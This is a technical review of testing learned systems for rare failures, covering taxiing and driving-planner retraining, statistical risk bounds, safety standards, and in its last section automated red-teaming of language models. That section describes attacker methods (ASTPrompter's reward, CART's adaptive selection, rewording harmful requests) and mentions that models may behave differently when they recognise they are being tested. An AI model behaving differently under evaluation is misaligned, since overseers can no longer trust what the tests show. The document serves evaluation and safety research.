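*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) follows a perception network from the search for failures through retraining. The network is part of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a wing camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they couldn't tell in advance which conditions the images left out.

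Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Most tests started it up to 8 metres away, so the specification gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The tests varied its position along and across the runway, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the specification 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent of the time.

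Fremont and colleagues then plotted the robustness value against each setting. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. Surprisingly, it did badly under clear skies at two or three in the afternoon, even though the picture was bright and it did very well at noon.

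In the images, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. They therefore repeated the clear-sky runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, and the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs met the specification, so better perception would have prevented the failures.

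For the repair, new networks were trained on as many images as the original. The table shows the results on the same mix of test scenes.

| Network | Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | chosen before the search | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | low-discrepancy sequence of scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | more scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

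Most of the improvement came from the generic images, which removed about 60 per cent of the failures without targeting any of them. The retrained network also performed consistently across the day. But its training images came from the same description of scenes as the tests, in which every hour from 6 am to 6 pm was equally likely. The 82 per cent therefore applies to scenes like those in its training, and the figure could differ for an airport's real mix of hours and weather.

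The crossing remained a problem, so half the images in the specialised training set came from the stretch around it, up from a fifth. The network trained on this set rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway, so it might be the worst of the three at an airport without a crossing.

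Adding known failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues continued training the generic network with 20 per cent more images. Ordinary random images raised its success rate from 82 to 85 per cent. Images drawn from a distribution fitted to its failures left the rate at 82 per cent, and images of the crossing alone reduced it to 73 per cent. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so chance may explain differences of a few points, but probably not the nine-point fall.

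### Fifty scenes for each planner

Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on the dangerous scenes from their quality-diversity search. Each planner received 50 scenes, with the computed escape path as the training target. The researchers repeated these scenes eight times and mixed them with ordinary driving, so they made up about 14 per cent of the training samples. Before fine-tuning, SparseDrive crashed in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26, so not every scene was a confirmed failure.

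The table gives collision rates in the NeuroNCAP crash tests. All rows but the first are averages over three training runs.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Attacks found against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Attacks found against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Vehicles that pass close, aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
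| Recovery from a disturbed path, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |

Each planner improved most when trained on the attacks found against itself. SparseDrive gained 15.8 points from its own attacks and 12.3 from DiffusionDrive's, while DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 points from its own and only 6.7 from SparseDrive's. Training on the attacks on SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive no more than training on scripted scenes did, once Seyam and colleagues gave the scripted scenes the same kind of escape path as the attacks. DiffusionDrive's rate was 30.8 per cent in both cases. The scripted scenes in the table used escape paths from a different method.

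The crash tests use different drives and a different renderer from the training scenes, so the planners can't have passed by memorising images. DiffusionDrive apparently learned something more general than how to escape the attacks it trained on, because its score against oncoming vehicles rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5 even though its training scenes contained almost no head-on attacks. Its collision rate varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

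### The same data, two planners

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) generated training scenes without first searching for a planner's failures. They rebuilt ordinary nuScenes drives with Gaussian splatting, put a vehicle on a collision course and computed a path that avoids it by braking or steering. After fine-tuning on 100 such scenarios, SparseDrive's NeuroNCAP collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. UniAD's fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. UniAD hit fewer stationary vehicles but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones.

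In an open-loop test, fine-tuning appeared to improve UniAD and make SparseDrive slightly worse, although only SparseDrive learned to avoid crashes in closed loop. On 20 dangerous scenarios kept out of training, the distance between UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead and the computed safe path fell from 16.8 to 2 metres. SparseDrive's error rose from 2 to 2.4 metres.

SparseDrive plans from a fixed set of typical paths, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones to the original 18. Adding the paths without retraining raised its collision rate to 57 per cent, so the improvement required the training too. They suspect that the evasive paths helped SparseDrive use the new data, but they didn't test this.

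The 28.2 per cent may be somewhat optimistic, because Theocharous and colleagues apparently used the same test, NeuroNCAP, both to choose the version of SparseDrive and to report the result. They kept the version from the second of five passes through the training data because its closed-loop performance peaked there, and NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they describe.

### Why does SparseDrive start at 28 per cent in one study and 53 in the other?

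Neither study explains the difference. The planner seems to be the same, because both report an average error of 0.61 metres for the unmodified SparseDrive on ordinary nuScenes drives. Most of the gap comes from the crash tests with stationary vehicles. Theocharous and colleagues found collisions in 56.3 per cent of those runs. Seyam and colleagues report a score of 4.935 out of 5. Since a run with a collision loses at least one point, at most 6.5 per cent of their runs can have ended in one.

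*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) and *ImagiDrive* (2025) both list a third figure for the published SparseDrive, 93.9 per cent. This figure excludes post-processing, a final step that adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured a collision rate of 92.5 per cent for VAD without this step and 50.7 per cent with it, using the same network. The studies may have handled SparseDrive's own collision check differently, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell.

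Ordinary variation between reruns is probably too small to explain the gap. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reran UniAD and got 63.9 per cent, compared with the published 68.7. The results before and after fine-tuning can therefore be compared within each study but not between the two. SparseDrive's rate after fine-tuning in one study is almost the same as its rate before fine-tuning in the other.

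### Repairing the planner leaves perception as it was

Both driving studies froze the perception networks and retrained only the parts that predict motion and plan. Seyam and colleagues justify this with their finding that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions. In the running example, a retrained planner might keep a longer gap or brake harder once the lead car is detected again, but it would still receive no detection of that car during the twelve missed images.

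SparseDrive detected the other vehicle slightly more often after the CriticalScenes training, in 96.7 per cent of cases instead of 93.5. Its detector hadn't changed, so the rate probably rose because the car drove differently and its cameras recorded different images.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driking* shows how many collisions such a repair can fail to prevent. On recorded nuScenes drives, 10.6 to 20.7 per cent of the collisions in four driving systems' plans were with objects the system hadn't detected. The paper also tested a monitor that reads a planner's internal signals and brakes when they indicate a coming collision. The monitor cut UniAD's NeuroNCAP collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent without retraining UniAD. But on the recorded drives, it caught few of UniAD's collisions with undetected objects.

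### Old failures make a poor test

Suppose an engineer finds 40 simulated scenes in which a network fails to detect a car against low sun, then retrains the network until it passes all 40. The retrained network may detect cars against low sun in general, or only in those 40 scenes. Some of the scenes might also have passed without retraining, because repeated runs of the same scene can end differently.

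The old failure probability doesn't carry over either. If both systems face the same disturbance model, the new probability is

μ_new = μ_old − P(only the old system fails) + P(only the new system fails).

Rerunning the old failures gives information only about the first correction, not the second, which covers runs that used to be safe. The second correction can matter. The specialised taxiing network, for example, got worse on parts of the runway that had caused little trouble.

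An engineer who uses importance sampling also has to fit a new proposal distribution to the retrained system. A distribution fitted to the old failures in low sun may never produce the spray in which the retrained network fails.

### What a fair retest needs

A fair retest starts with a fresh search of the retrained system, using new random seeds and the same budget. Fremont and colleagues ran one on their generic network with the cross-entropy method. After about 1,200 runs, the search had placed 95 per cent of its starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, around the crossing where the network still failed. They completed the full cycle only once, and they consider the remaining 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers still mostly use such feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round of training.

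The engineer should also keep whole types of failure out of the training data, rather than random examples. If she trains on low sun and glare from wet roads, she can test on headlights at night to see whether the network has learned to cope with strong light in general. All variants of one scene should go in the same set, either training or test, as Theocharous and colleagues arranged for their 20 test scenarios. The uncertainty also depends on the number of scenes. NeuroNCAP's thousands of runs come from only 14 recorded drives, and when the study of the braking monitor resampled whole drives to calculate its error margins, only large differences between methods were clear.

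SparseDrive's average error on ordinary driving in nuScenes rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 metres, after the fine-tuning by Seyam and colleagues. After the CriticalScenes training it rose to 1.09 metres. This error is the distance from the recorded driver's path, so a larger one isn't necessarily dangerous. But neither study tested the retrained model on ordinary drives in closed loop, where unnecessary braking would show.

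NeuroNCAP can't show whether a car has learned to brake needlessly, because a car that avoids the collision gets full marks even if it stays stopped afterwards. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scripted scenes where the correct response was always to brake as hard as possible, its collision rate was 33.1 per cent, close to the 30.8 per cent it reached when trained on computed escape paths. A braking system that learned to stop whenever the sun is low could pass every low-sun crash test but would be a hazard to any lorry close behind.

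## What does the search show about the risk that remains?

A new search on a retrained system finds either a counterexample or nothing. A counterexample proves that the system can fail in the simulator and, if the disturbance model is right, sets a minimum for the failure probability. In the running example, with independent misses one time in 100, the run with twelve misses and no others has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, so the system must fail at least that often. Further counterexamples raise the minimum but never give a maximum. With continuous noise, they don't give a minimum above zero either, because any single run has a probability of zero.

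A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret than one that does. The system may be safe everywhere in the search space, the optimiser may have got stuck far from a failure, or the budget may have run out as it was approaching one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that however long an automated tester runs without finding a bug, nobody can say with any confidence that none exists. A tester can sometimes put an upper limit on how often failures occur, but only with random runs.

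### No failures in N random runs

Suppose each run fails with probability μ. The chance that N independent runs, drawn from the disturbance model, all pass is (1 − μ)^N. To find the largest μ that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, set

(1 − μ)^N = 0.05, so N ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small μ, ln(1 − μ) is approximately −μ, which gives μ ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the failure probability were above 3/N, a tester would see N runs without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time.

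The truck that completed 2,000 random cut-ins without a collision therefore has an upper bound on its collision risk of 0.15 per cent per cut-in, or one in 667. For the emergency brake that Innes and Ramamoorthy tested, 10,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 3 in 10,000. Their importance sampling estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound is consistent with this figure but doesn't support it, since a brake that fails on average once in 10,000 stops could also complete 10,000 runs without a failure and have the same bound.

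Testing a vehicle against a road safety target takes far more runs. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is the right order of magnitude only for fatal accidents. By the rule of three, a vehicle would have to drive 200 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

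In their survey, Corso and colleagues use a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a misleading clean result to at most 2e^(−2Nμ²). For 2,000 clean runs this gives an upper limit of 3 per cent, twenty times the limit from the rule of three. The gap widens for rarer failures. To show a rate below one in a million, a tester would need 1.8 trillion clean runs by Hoeffding's inequality and three million by the rule of three.

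The rule of three is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose a system passed 1,400 NeuroNCAP runs, 100 from each of the 14 recorded drives. If the outcome depends mainly on the drive, the effective sample size is 14 and the upper bound is 19 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. All the runs must also use the same software, so an engineer who repairs a failure has to start counting again from zero.

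### Why a search budget is not a sample size

The rule of three does not hold for an adaptive search, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones. Suppose an optimiser finds that rain lowers the score a little, uses all 3,000 runs on rain without a failure, and never tries a low sun. The rule would put the failure probability below 0.1 per cent. But if low sun occurs in 2 per cent of encounters and always hides the lead car, the true probability is 2 per cent. A random sample of 3,000 encounters would have included low sun about sixty times.

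A set of 3,000 runs aimed at the hardest scenes should count for more than 3,000 random ones if the search moves towards failures, but a clean result doesn't show that it did. A tester can check this by planting a fault. To test their measure for comparing real and synthetic images, Safaei and colleagues similarly built a case with a known discrepancy and confirmed that the measure detected it. For a search, an engineer could alter the detector so that it loses cars in low sun, then see whether the search finds the problem within its usual number of runs. If the search misses the planted fault, a clean result on the unaltered detector means little. Finding it shows that the search can find faults of that kind, though perhaps not others.

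Reweighting can restore a valid bound if every run comes from a known proposal distribution q. Let W be the largest weight, p/q, of any failing run, including those that nobody has found. Then

μ = Σ p(x) ≤ W Σ q(x) ≤ 3W/N,

where both sums cover all failing runs. The second sum is the probability that a run drawn from q fails, so the rule of three limits it to 3/N after N clean runs. If q concentrates on the failures, W is small and the bound is better than 3/N. If q almost never produces some failure, W is enormous and the bound is useless. The difficulty is that the tester doesn't know W, because she hasn't found any failures.

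She can limit W by drawing a share s of the runs at random from the disturbance model. Then q(x) is at least s × p(x) everywhere, so W is at most 1/s and the bound is 3/(sN). With 10,000 clean tests, the random fifth that Yang and colleagues recommended gives a bound of 0.15 per cent. The 2,000 random tests would give the same bound alone, so the other 8,000 don't change it. Simulated annealing and tree search have no formula for the probability of choosing a given run, so their runs can't be reweighted.

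Corso and colleagues suggest treating large weights as a sign of a poor proposal, but this works only if the search happens to draw a run with a large weight. They also describe measures of coverage for cases where failures are extremely rare or no disturbance model is available. One of these, *dispersion*, is the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no tested run. Halving this radius takes roughly eight times as many runs if the disturbance has three settings, and about a thousand times as many if it has ten. Even a very small gap between tested runs can contain an isolated failure, such as the one Dreossi and colleagues found in Inception-v3.

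### An upper bound with a certificate

Importance sampling can miss a whole group of failures even when its estimated error is small. Arief and colleagues prove this for a case with a single disturbance. Suppose that a vehicle fails if its estimate of the gap is wrong by at least 4 standard deviations in either direction. It brakes late if the estimate is too large and brakes hard in front of a lorry if the estimate is too small. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the failure probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who moves the curve's centre to +4 will see only late braking, so her estimate will be half the true value, however stable it looks. If errors of −3 were enough to cause dangerous hard braking, her estimate would be less than a fortieth of the true value.

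A safe proposal therefore needs a peak at every *dominating point*, which is the most likely failure in its part of the disturbance space. Arief and colleagues can't guarantee that they will find all of these points for an unknown system, so they calculate an upper bound on the failure probability instead. The bound relies on what they call *orthogonal monotonicity*, the assumption that making the disturbances more extreme never turns a failing run into a safe one.

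The first step is to collect runs with any search method and label each one safe or failing. Suppose a vehicle stays safe with 20 millimetres of rain an hour and a position error of 1 metre. Assuming that milder conditions never make a safe vehicle fail, this one run shows that every combination of less rain and a smaller error is also safe. All conditions not shown to be safe in this way count as possible failures. They include every real failure, so their total probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

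The edge of the region has thousands of corners, and each would need its own peak in the proposal. The method therefore trains a neural network to learn a smoother region that still contains all of the original. In the driving test described below, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Finally, the method estimates the probability of the smoother region by importance sampling. This step needs no simulation, because the network classifies each sample as inside or outside the region.

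Arief and colleagues first tried the new method on a problem with two disturbances and a known failure probability as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single peak gave estimates about 50 per cent too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. The new method's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value.

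In the driving test, a car followed another whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute, giving 15 disturbances. To check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, the method needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to reach a relative error of around 1 per cent. Random sampling would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. The 1 per cent error covers only the calculation of the bound, and it is unknown how close the bound is to the real crash rate, because random sampling produced no crash to compare it with.

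The following car used a textbook driver model that always knew the true gap, so the experiment didn't involve perception. Arief and colleagues describe this task as close to monotonic, which is plausible because harder braking by the lead car generally makes a crash more likely. Learned perception isn't reliably monotonic. TaxiNet steered worse in bright afternoon light than at noon, and Inception-v3's isolated miss was surrounded by correct answers. If a run with more extreme settings than such a miss were safe, the method would mark the whole rectangle containing the miss as safe, and the supposed upper bound could then be too low.

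The method also assumes that the disturbances follow a bell curve or a similar distribution without heavy tails. A missed image doesn't fit a bell curve well because it is a yes-or-no event, and neither does glare that blinds a camera for a whole encounter. For tasks that aren't monotonic, Arief and colleagues suggest training a network to describe the disturbances in a new way that makes the task monotonic. A tester would then have to show that the new description is monotonic for her detector, which requires much of the knowledge about its failures that she lacks.

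### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Research on software fuzzing offers an estimate that doesn't assume monotonicity. Böhme compares a tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rain forest and wants to know how many species she has missed. If she caught many species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't caught.

The *Good–Turing estimator* expresses this as a number. If f₁ kinds of behaviour have each occurred exactly once in n random tests, the probability that the next test reveals a new kind is about f₁/n. To see why, let pᵢ be the probability of kind i. The chance that n tests miss it and the next one reveals it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the sum of these chances over all kinds is the probability that the next test reveals a new kind. The expected value of f₁/n is almost the same sum, with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ in place of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

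Suppose 1,000 random runs produce 20 crashes. Low sun causes 12 of them, spray causes 5, and three other causes produce one each. The estimated probability that the next run crashes from a new cause is 3 in 1,000.

A tester who has found no bugs can count the parts of the program that each test reaches. A first bug would count as new behaviour, so the probability of seeing any new behaviour is an upper limit on the probability of finding a bug. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show how loose this limit can be. In their illustration, the hundredth test enters a rarely used branch of a program and reaches about a thousand new elements. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of new behaviour then jumps to 10.2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that reached a unique element, and get 3 in 100. On four programs with known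 bugs, even their improved estimate was about 40 to 350 times higher than the actual chance of finding a new bug, though for a safety argument it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

Adaptive search can cause errors in the other direction. A modern fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further, so its chance of finding a particular bug changes as it runs. In 2018, Böhme reported good estimates on six programs even with an adaptive fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk of an adaptive campaign. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run many times longer. Lee and Böhme later used eight programs to test three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing. One was at least a hundred times too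 low on every program, and the other two were on average about 30 and 70 times too high.

This method is also hard to apply to a vehicle, because a neural network executes nearly the same code for every image, so counting which parts of the program have run reveals almost nothing. The tester has to define kinds of scene or failure instead, and the estimate depends on those definitions. If she puts all 20 crashes in the example into one group called "braked too late", no kind has occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new one falls from 3 in 1,000 to zero. Even with a sensible grouping, an estimate of zero includes no safety margin, and a cause of failure with a probability of one in 1,000 can easily be absent from 1,000 runs.

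Whether the estimate applies also depends on where the next test comes from. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies it to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. This makes sense for security, because attackers use fuzzers too. A car's next scene comes from the road, so the estimate applies to driving only if the tests follow the mix of conditions there.

### Where the rest of the risk lies

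A perfect bound on simulated failures would still leave out two parts of the real risk. Let s be the failure probability per kilometre in the simulator and e the amount by which the real figure differs because the simulator is inaccurate. Let m be the share of driving that happens in conditions the simulator lacks, and r the failure probability per kilometre in those conditions. Then

real risk = (1 − m)(s + e) + m r.

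Suppose a maker has shown that s is at most 10⁻⁸, and the simulator is accurate, so e is zero. The missing conditions make up one kilometre in 100,000, and the vehicle fails in 1 per cent of those kilometres. These conditions add 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ to the total, which is ten times the bound on s. If the maker then ran a hundred times as many simulations and lowered that bound to 10⁻¹⁰, the total would fall by only 9 per cent.

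Recorded road driving can put an upper bound on m. If engineers examine 300,000 independent kilometres of it and find nothing that the simulator lacks, the rule of three puts m at no more than 10⁻⁵. But r is unknown for conditions that nobody has identified. If the vehicle might fail every time it meets one, engineers have to show that m is below 10⁻⁸, which takes 300 million kilometres, as many as testing the vehicle directly. Recordings are more useful when they reveal a missing condition, because engineers can then add it to the simulator and measure how the vehicle handles it.

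One way to allow for the simulator's own errors is to require a safety margin. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how the risk measured on one system can provide an upper bound on the risk of a modified version. For example, if the real gap were never more than 1 metre smaller than the simulated one, a vehicle that kept at least 3 metres in simulation would keep at least 2 metres on the road.

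The track tests by Fremont and colleagues suggest how large the margin might have to be. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but a real run of the same case came within 1.94 metres. To cover that 3.9-metre difference, the researchers would have had to raise their limit from 2.5 to 6.4 metres. All seven simulated cases they took to the track, including the two they labelled safe, would have violated the higher limit. A small margin is especially hard to defend when perception errors are possible, because the outcome can change completely if the detector misses the pedestrian on the track but not in the simulator.

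### What standards and regulators ask for

None of the main standards treats a search that finds no failures as proof of safety. ISO still lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as the published one, and a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. The 2022 edition offers a general argument framework and guidance, and sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. A search moves scenarios from "unknown and hazardous" to "known and hazardous", where engineers can fix the cause, but the number it moves doesn't show how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

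UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement (2023), in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The latest edition is the third, from March 2023. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), announcing the first edition, listed tool qualification among the topics the safety argument must cover. A maker who relies on a simulator must therefore argue that the simulator is fit for that purpose.

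On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The rules also use a safety case and require the maker to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, says makers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests and keep monitoring vehicles after release. According to Connected Automated Driving's report on the draft, it set the standard at the level of a competent and careful human driver and included a framework for judging how credible the tests are. Two weeks before the vote, an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed that makers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This would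 help an assessor judge e and m in the formula above.

The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require makers who use virtual tests to assess the credibility of their simulation tools. The 2022 text also includes an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing directly that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by one vehicle. Makers therefore want to use simulation as evidence, even though they then have to justify the simulator.

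### What testers in industry say

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries. None described an established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough of what happens on the road. An engineering manager with ten years' experience warned that scenarios produced by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving.

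The experts judge a simulator by the purpose of the test. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. One senior engineer added that a network can behave differently after developers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. A search on the development version may therefore miss failures of the installed version, even with a better simulator.

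In practice, companies decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, measurements, mileage targets and experience. Two experts said time and resources limit how much they test. Two others described waiting until enough driving data have accumulated and the vehicle keeps behaving as expected. This resembles the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, but without a number for the chance that the next kilometre brings something new. On what counts as "safe enough", one expert who builds structured safety arguments said the top-level claim remains hard to settle.

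The researchers already knew seven of the nine experts or had contact with them through earlier projects, and relied on the experts' descriptions instead of observing any tests. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

### Fault-finding or evidence?

Some researchers regard search purely as a way to find faults. Arief and colleagues write that adaptive methods such as AST are easier to apply than formal verification but fall "short of rigor". On this view, a search is useful because engineers can repair the failures it finds, and finding none is a reason to try another search method. This view doesn't require a disturbance model, and it makes no claim that could be proved wrong by a condition the search left out. But a list of repaired faults doesn't help a manufacturer much in deciding whether to release the vehicle.

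Others want the results to support a numerical estimate of risk. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues critically analyse ISO 21448 in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), and aim to break the risk down into well-defined parts so that makers can validate each one quantitatively. Corso and colleagues allow for both approaches in their survey, where a tester may call a system safe if its estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold, or if she has found no failure after exploring the disturbances adequately. The second criterion depends on what "adequately" means, and no coverage measure currently settles that for camera images.

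The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can know the disturbance model and the simulator's errors precisely enough to support the claimed failure probability. Recorded driving and track tests might provide enough data for a bound of one in 1,000 per encounter, but they don't for 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and a more efficient search can't make up for the missing data. With learned perception, the case for fault-finding is therefore stronger at the failure rates that matter for release.

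A safety case can still include both kinds of result if it reports them separately. For the truck, it could report an upper bound of 0.15 per cent from 2,000 random cut-ins, given the assumed noise in the other vehicle's position. It could also report that two guided searches caused collisions, describe the noise responsible, and record what the engineers changed in response. Neither result would cover the truck's own perception, which the tests bypassed.

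## What carries over to automated red-teaming of language models?

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token using probabilities it computes from the text so far. In automated red-teaming, a program, often a second language model, searches for inputs that make the target model behave badly, for example by producing abuse or helping with a crime.

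Automated red-teaming of a language model works much like a search for crashes in simulation, and it has the same limits. Estimating the risk is harder for language models because there is no agreed distribution of what people ask them, whereas a vehicle tester can look up how often it rains.

### Matching the parts

| Vehicle testing | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| System under test: the driving system | The language model, alone or with tools |
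| Disturbance: rain, lost lidar points | A prompt or a whole conversation |
| Specification: the gap never falls below 2 metres | A judge, usually another model, that decides whether a reply is harmful |
| Robustness value | The judge's score |
| Disturbance model | How often people would send each prompt |

Language models are easier to test than vehicles in one respect, because a tester can run the real model on a real prompt without a simulator. This advantage shrinks when the model uses tools. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with imitation files, mailboxes and databases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls tool use the hardest case, because a tester may have to rebuild the state of outside systems. It adds that safety evaluations are generally recognisable as tests. Unlike a lidar detector,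 a language model might therefore behave differently because it is being tested.

The analogy between the judge and the specification is weaker. A simulator measures the gap between two cars exactly, but a judge makes mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A million replies then produce about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. A search that maximises the judge's score will also move towards replies the judge wrongly flags, just as a search over images moves towards badly rendered ones.

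Text also lacks the physical constraints of a simulator, where the laws of motion rule out impossible scenes and a slightly lower sun usually changes the image only slightly. Changing a few words in a prompt can completely change a language model's reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but the probability of a harmful reply often shifted by orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02 per cent to 45 per cent.

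### Adaptive stress testing with prompts

The most direct transfer from vehicle testing is ASTPrompter, which Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASTPrompter*. One of them, Mykel Kochenderfer, also helped develop adaptive stress testing. Their attacker is a language model that continues an ordinary online conversation and tries to make a second model, the defender, produce unsafe text. The attacker's reward is

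α × (unsafety of the reply) + ζ × (unsafety of prompt and reply together) + γ × log p(prompt) / (number of tokens in the prompt).

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, produces the two unsafety scores. The second score catches exchanges in which the prompt and reply seem harmless separately but not together. The last term comes from adaptive stress testing's reward for likely disturbances, with two changes. First, it is divided by length, so the reward no longer ranks prompts by their total probability. Second, p is the probability that the defender assigns to the prompt, given the conversation so far. This may differ greatly from how often a user would send it.

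In training, the attacker wrote two continuations at each turn, the defender replied to both, and the attacker learned to prefer the continuation with the higher reward. Hardy and colleagues then ran three-turn attacks on Llama-3.1 8B, starting from Reddit conversations that they had filtered for unsafe content. Log-perplexity is the average −log p per token, so lower values mean more likely prompts.

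| Source of the prompts | Unsafe replies | Average log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model trained on prompts known to cause toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Attack prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained copy of Llama | 2.6% | 3.07 |

The paper's summary reports about five times the success rate with prompts 2.1 times as likely. These figures seem to come from comparisons with different models. ASTPrompter succeeded 5.3 times as often as the model trained on toxic prompts, but that model's prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter and applies to each token.

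Hardy and colleagues also stress that ASTPrompter's log-perplexity is only 0.6 higher than the untrained copy's. But that difference is per token, so a 20-token prompt is e¹² (about 160,000) times less likely as a whole.

Lowering γ made attacks succeed more often but made the prompts less likely. A search that rewards only success therefore drifts towards text the defender would rarely write. The defenders had between one and eight billion parameters and no later safety training, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's chat assistants.

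They also used the attacks to retrain GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training. On one set of attacks, the average unsafety of its replies fell from 0.160 to 0.076. The attacks came from an existing attacker, TinyLlama, so the result doesn't show how the retrained GPT-2 would do against an attacker trained against it.

### One model, failure rates from 8 to 77 per cent

CART, which Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2026, adapts its tests to earlier results but doesn't reward likely prompts. A Challenger model writes each test, the Target responds, and a Judge scores the response. To choose the next category of risk, CART draws a random number for each category and picks the category with the highest number. For a category with f failures in n tests, the number comes from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1). A category with eight failures in ten tests gets 0.75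 on average, and one with none in ten gets 0.08. An untested category is equally likely to get any number from 0 to 1, so it has a chance of being picked.

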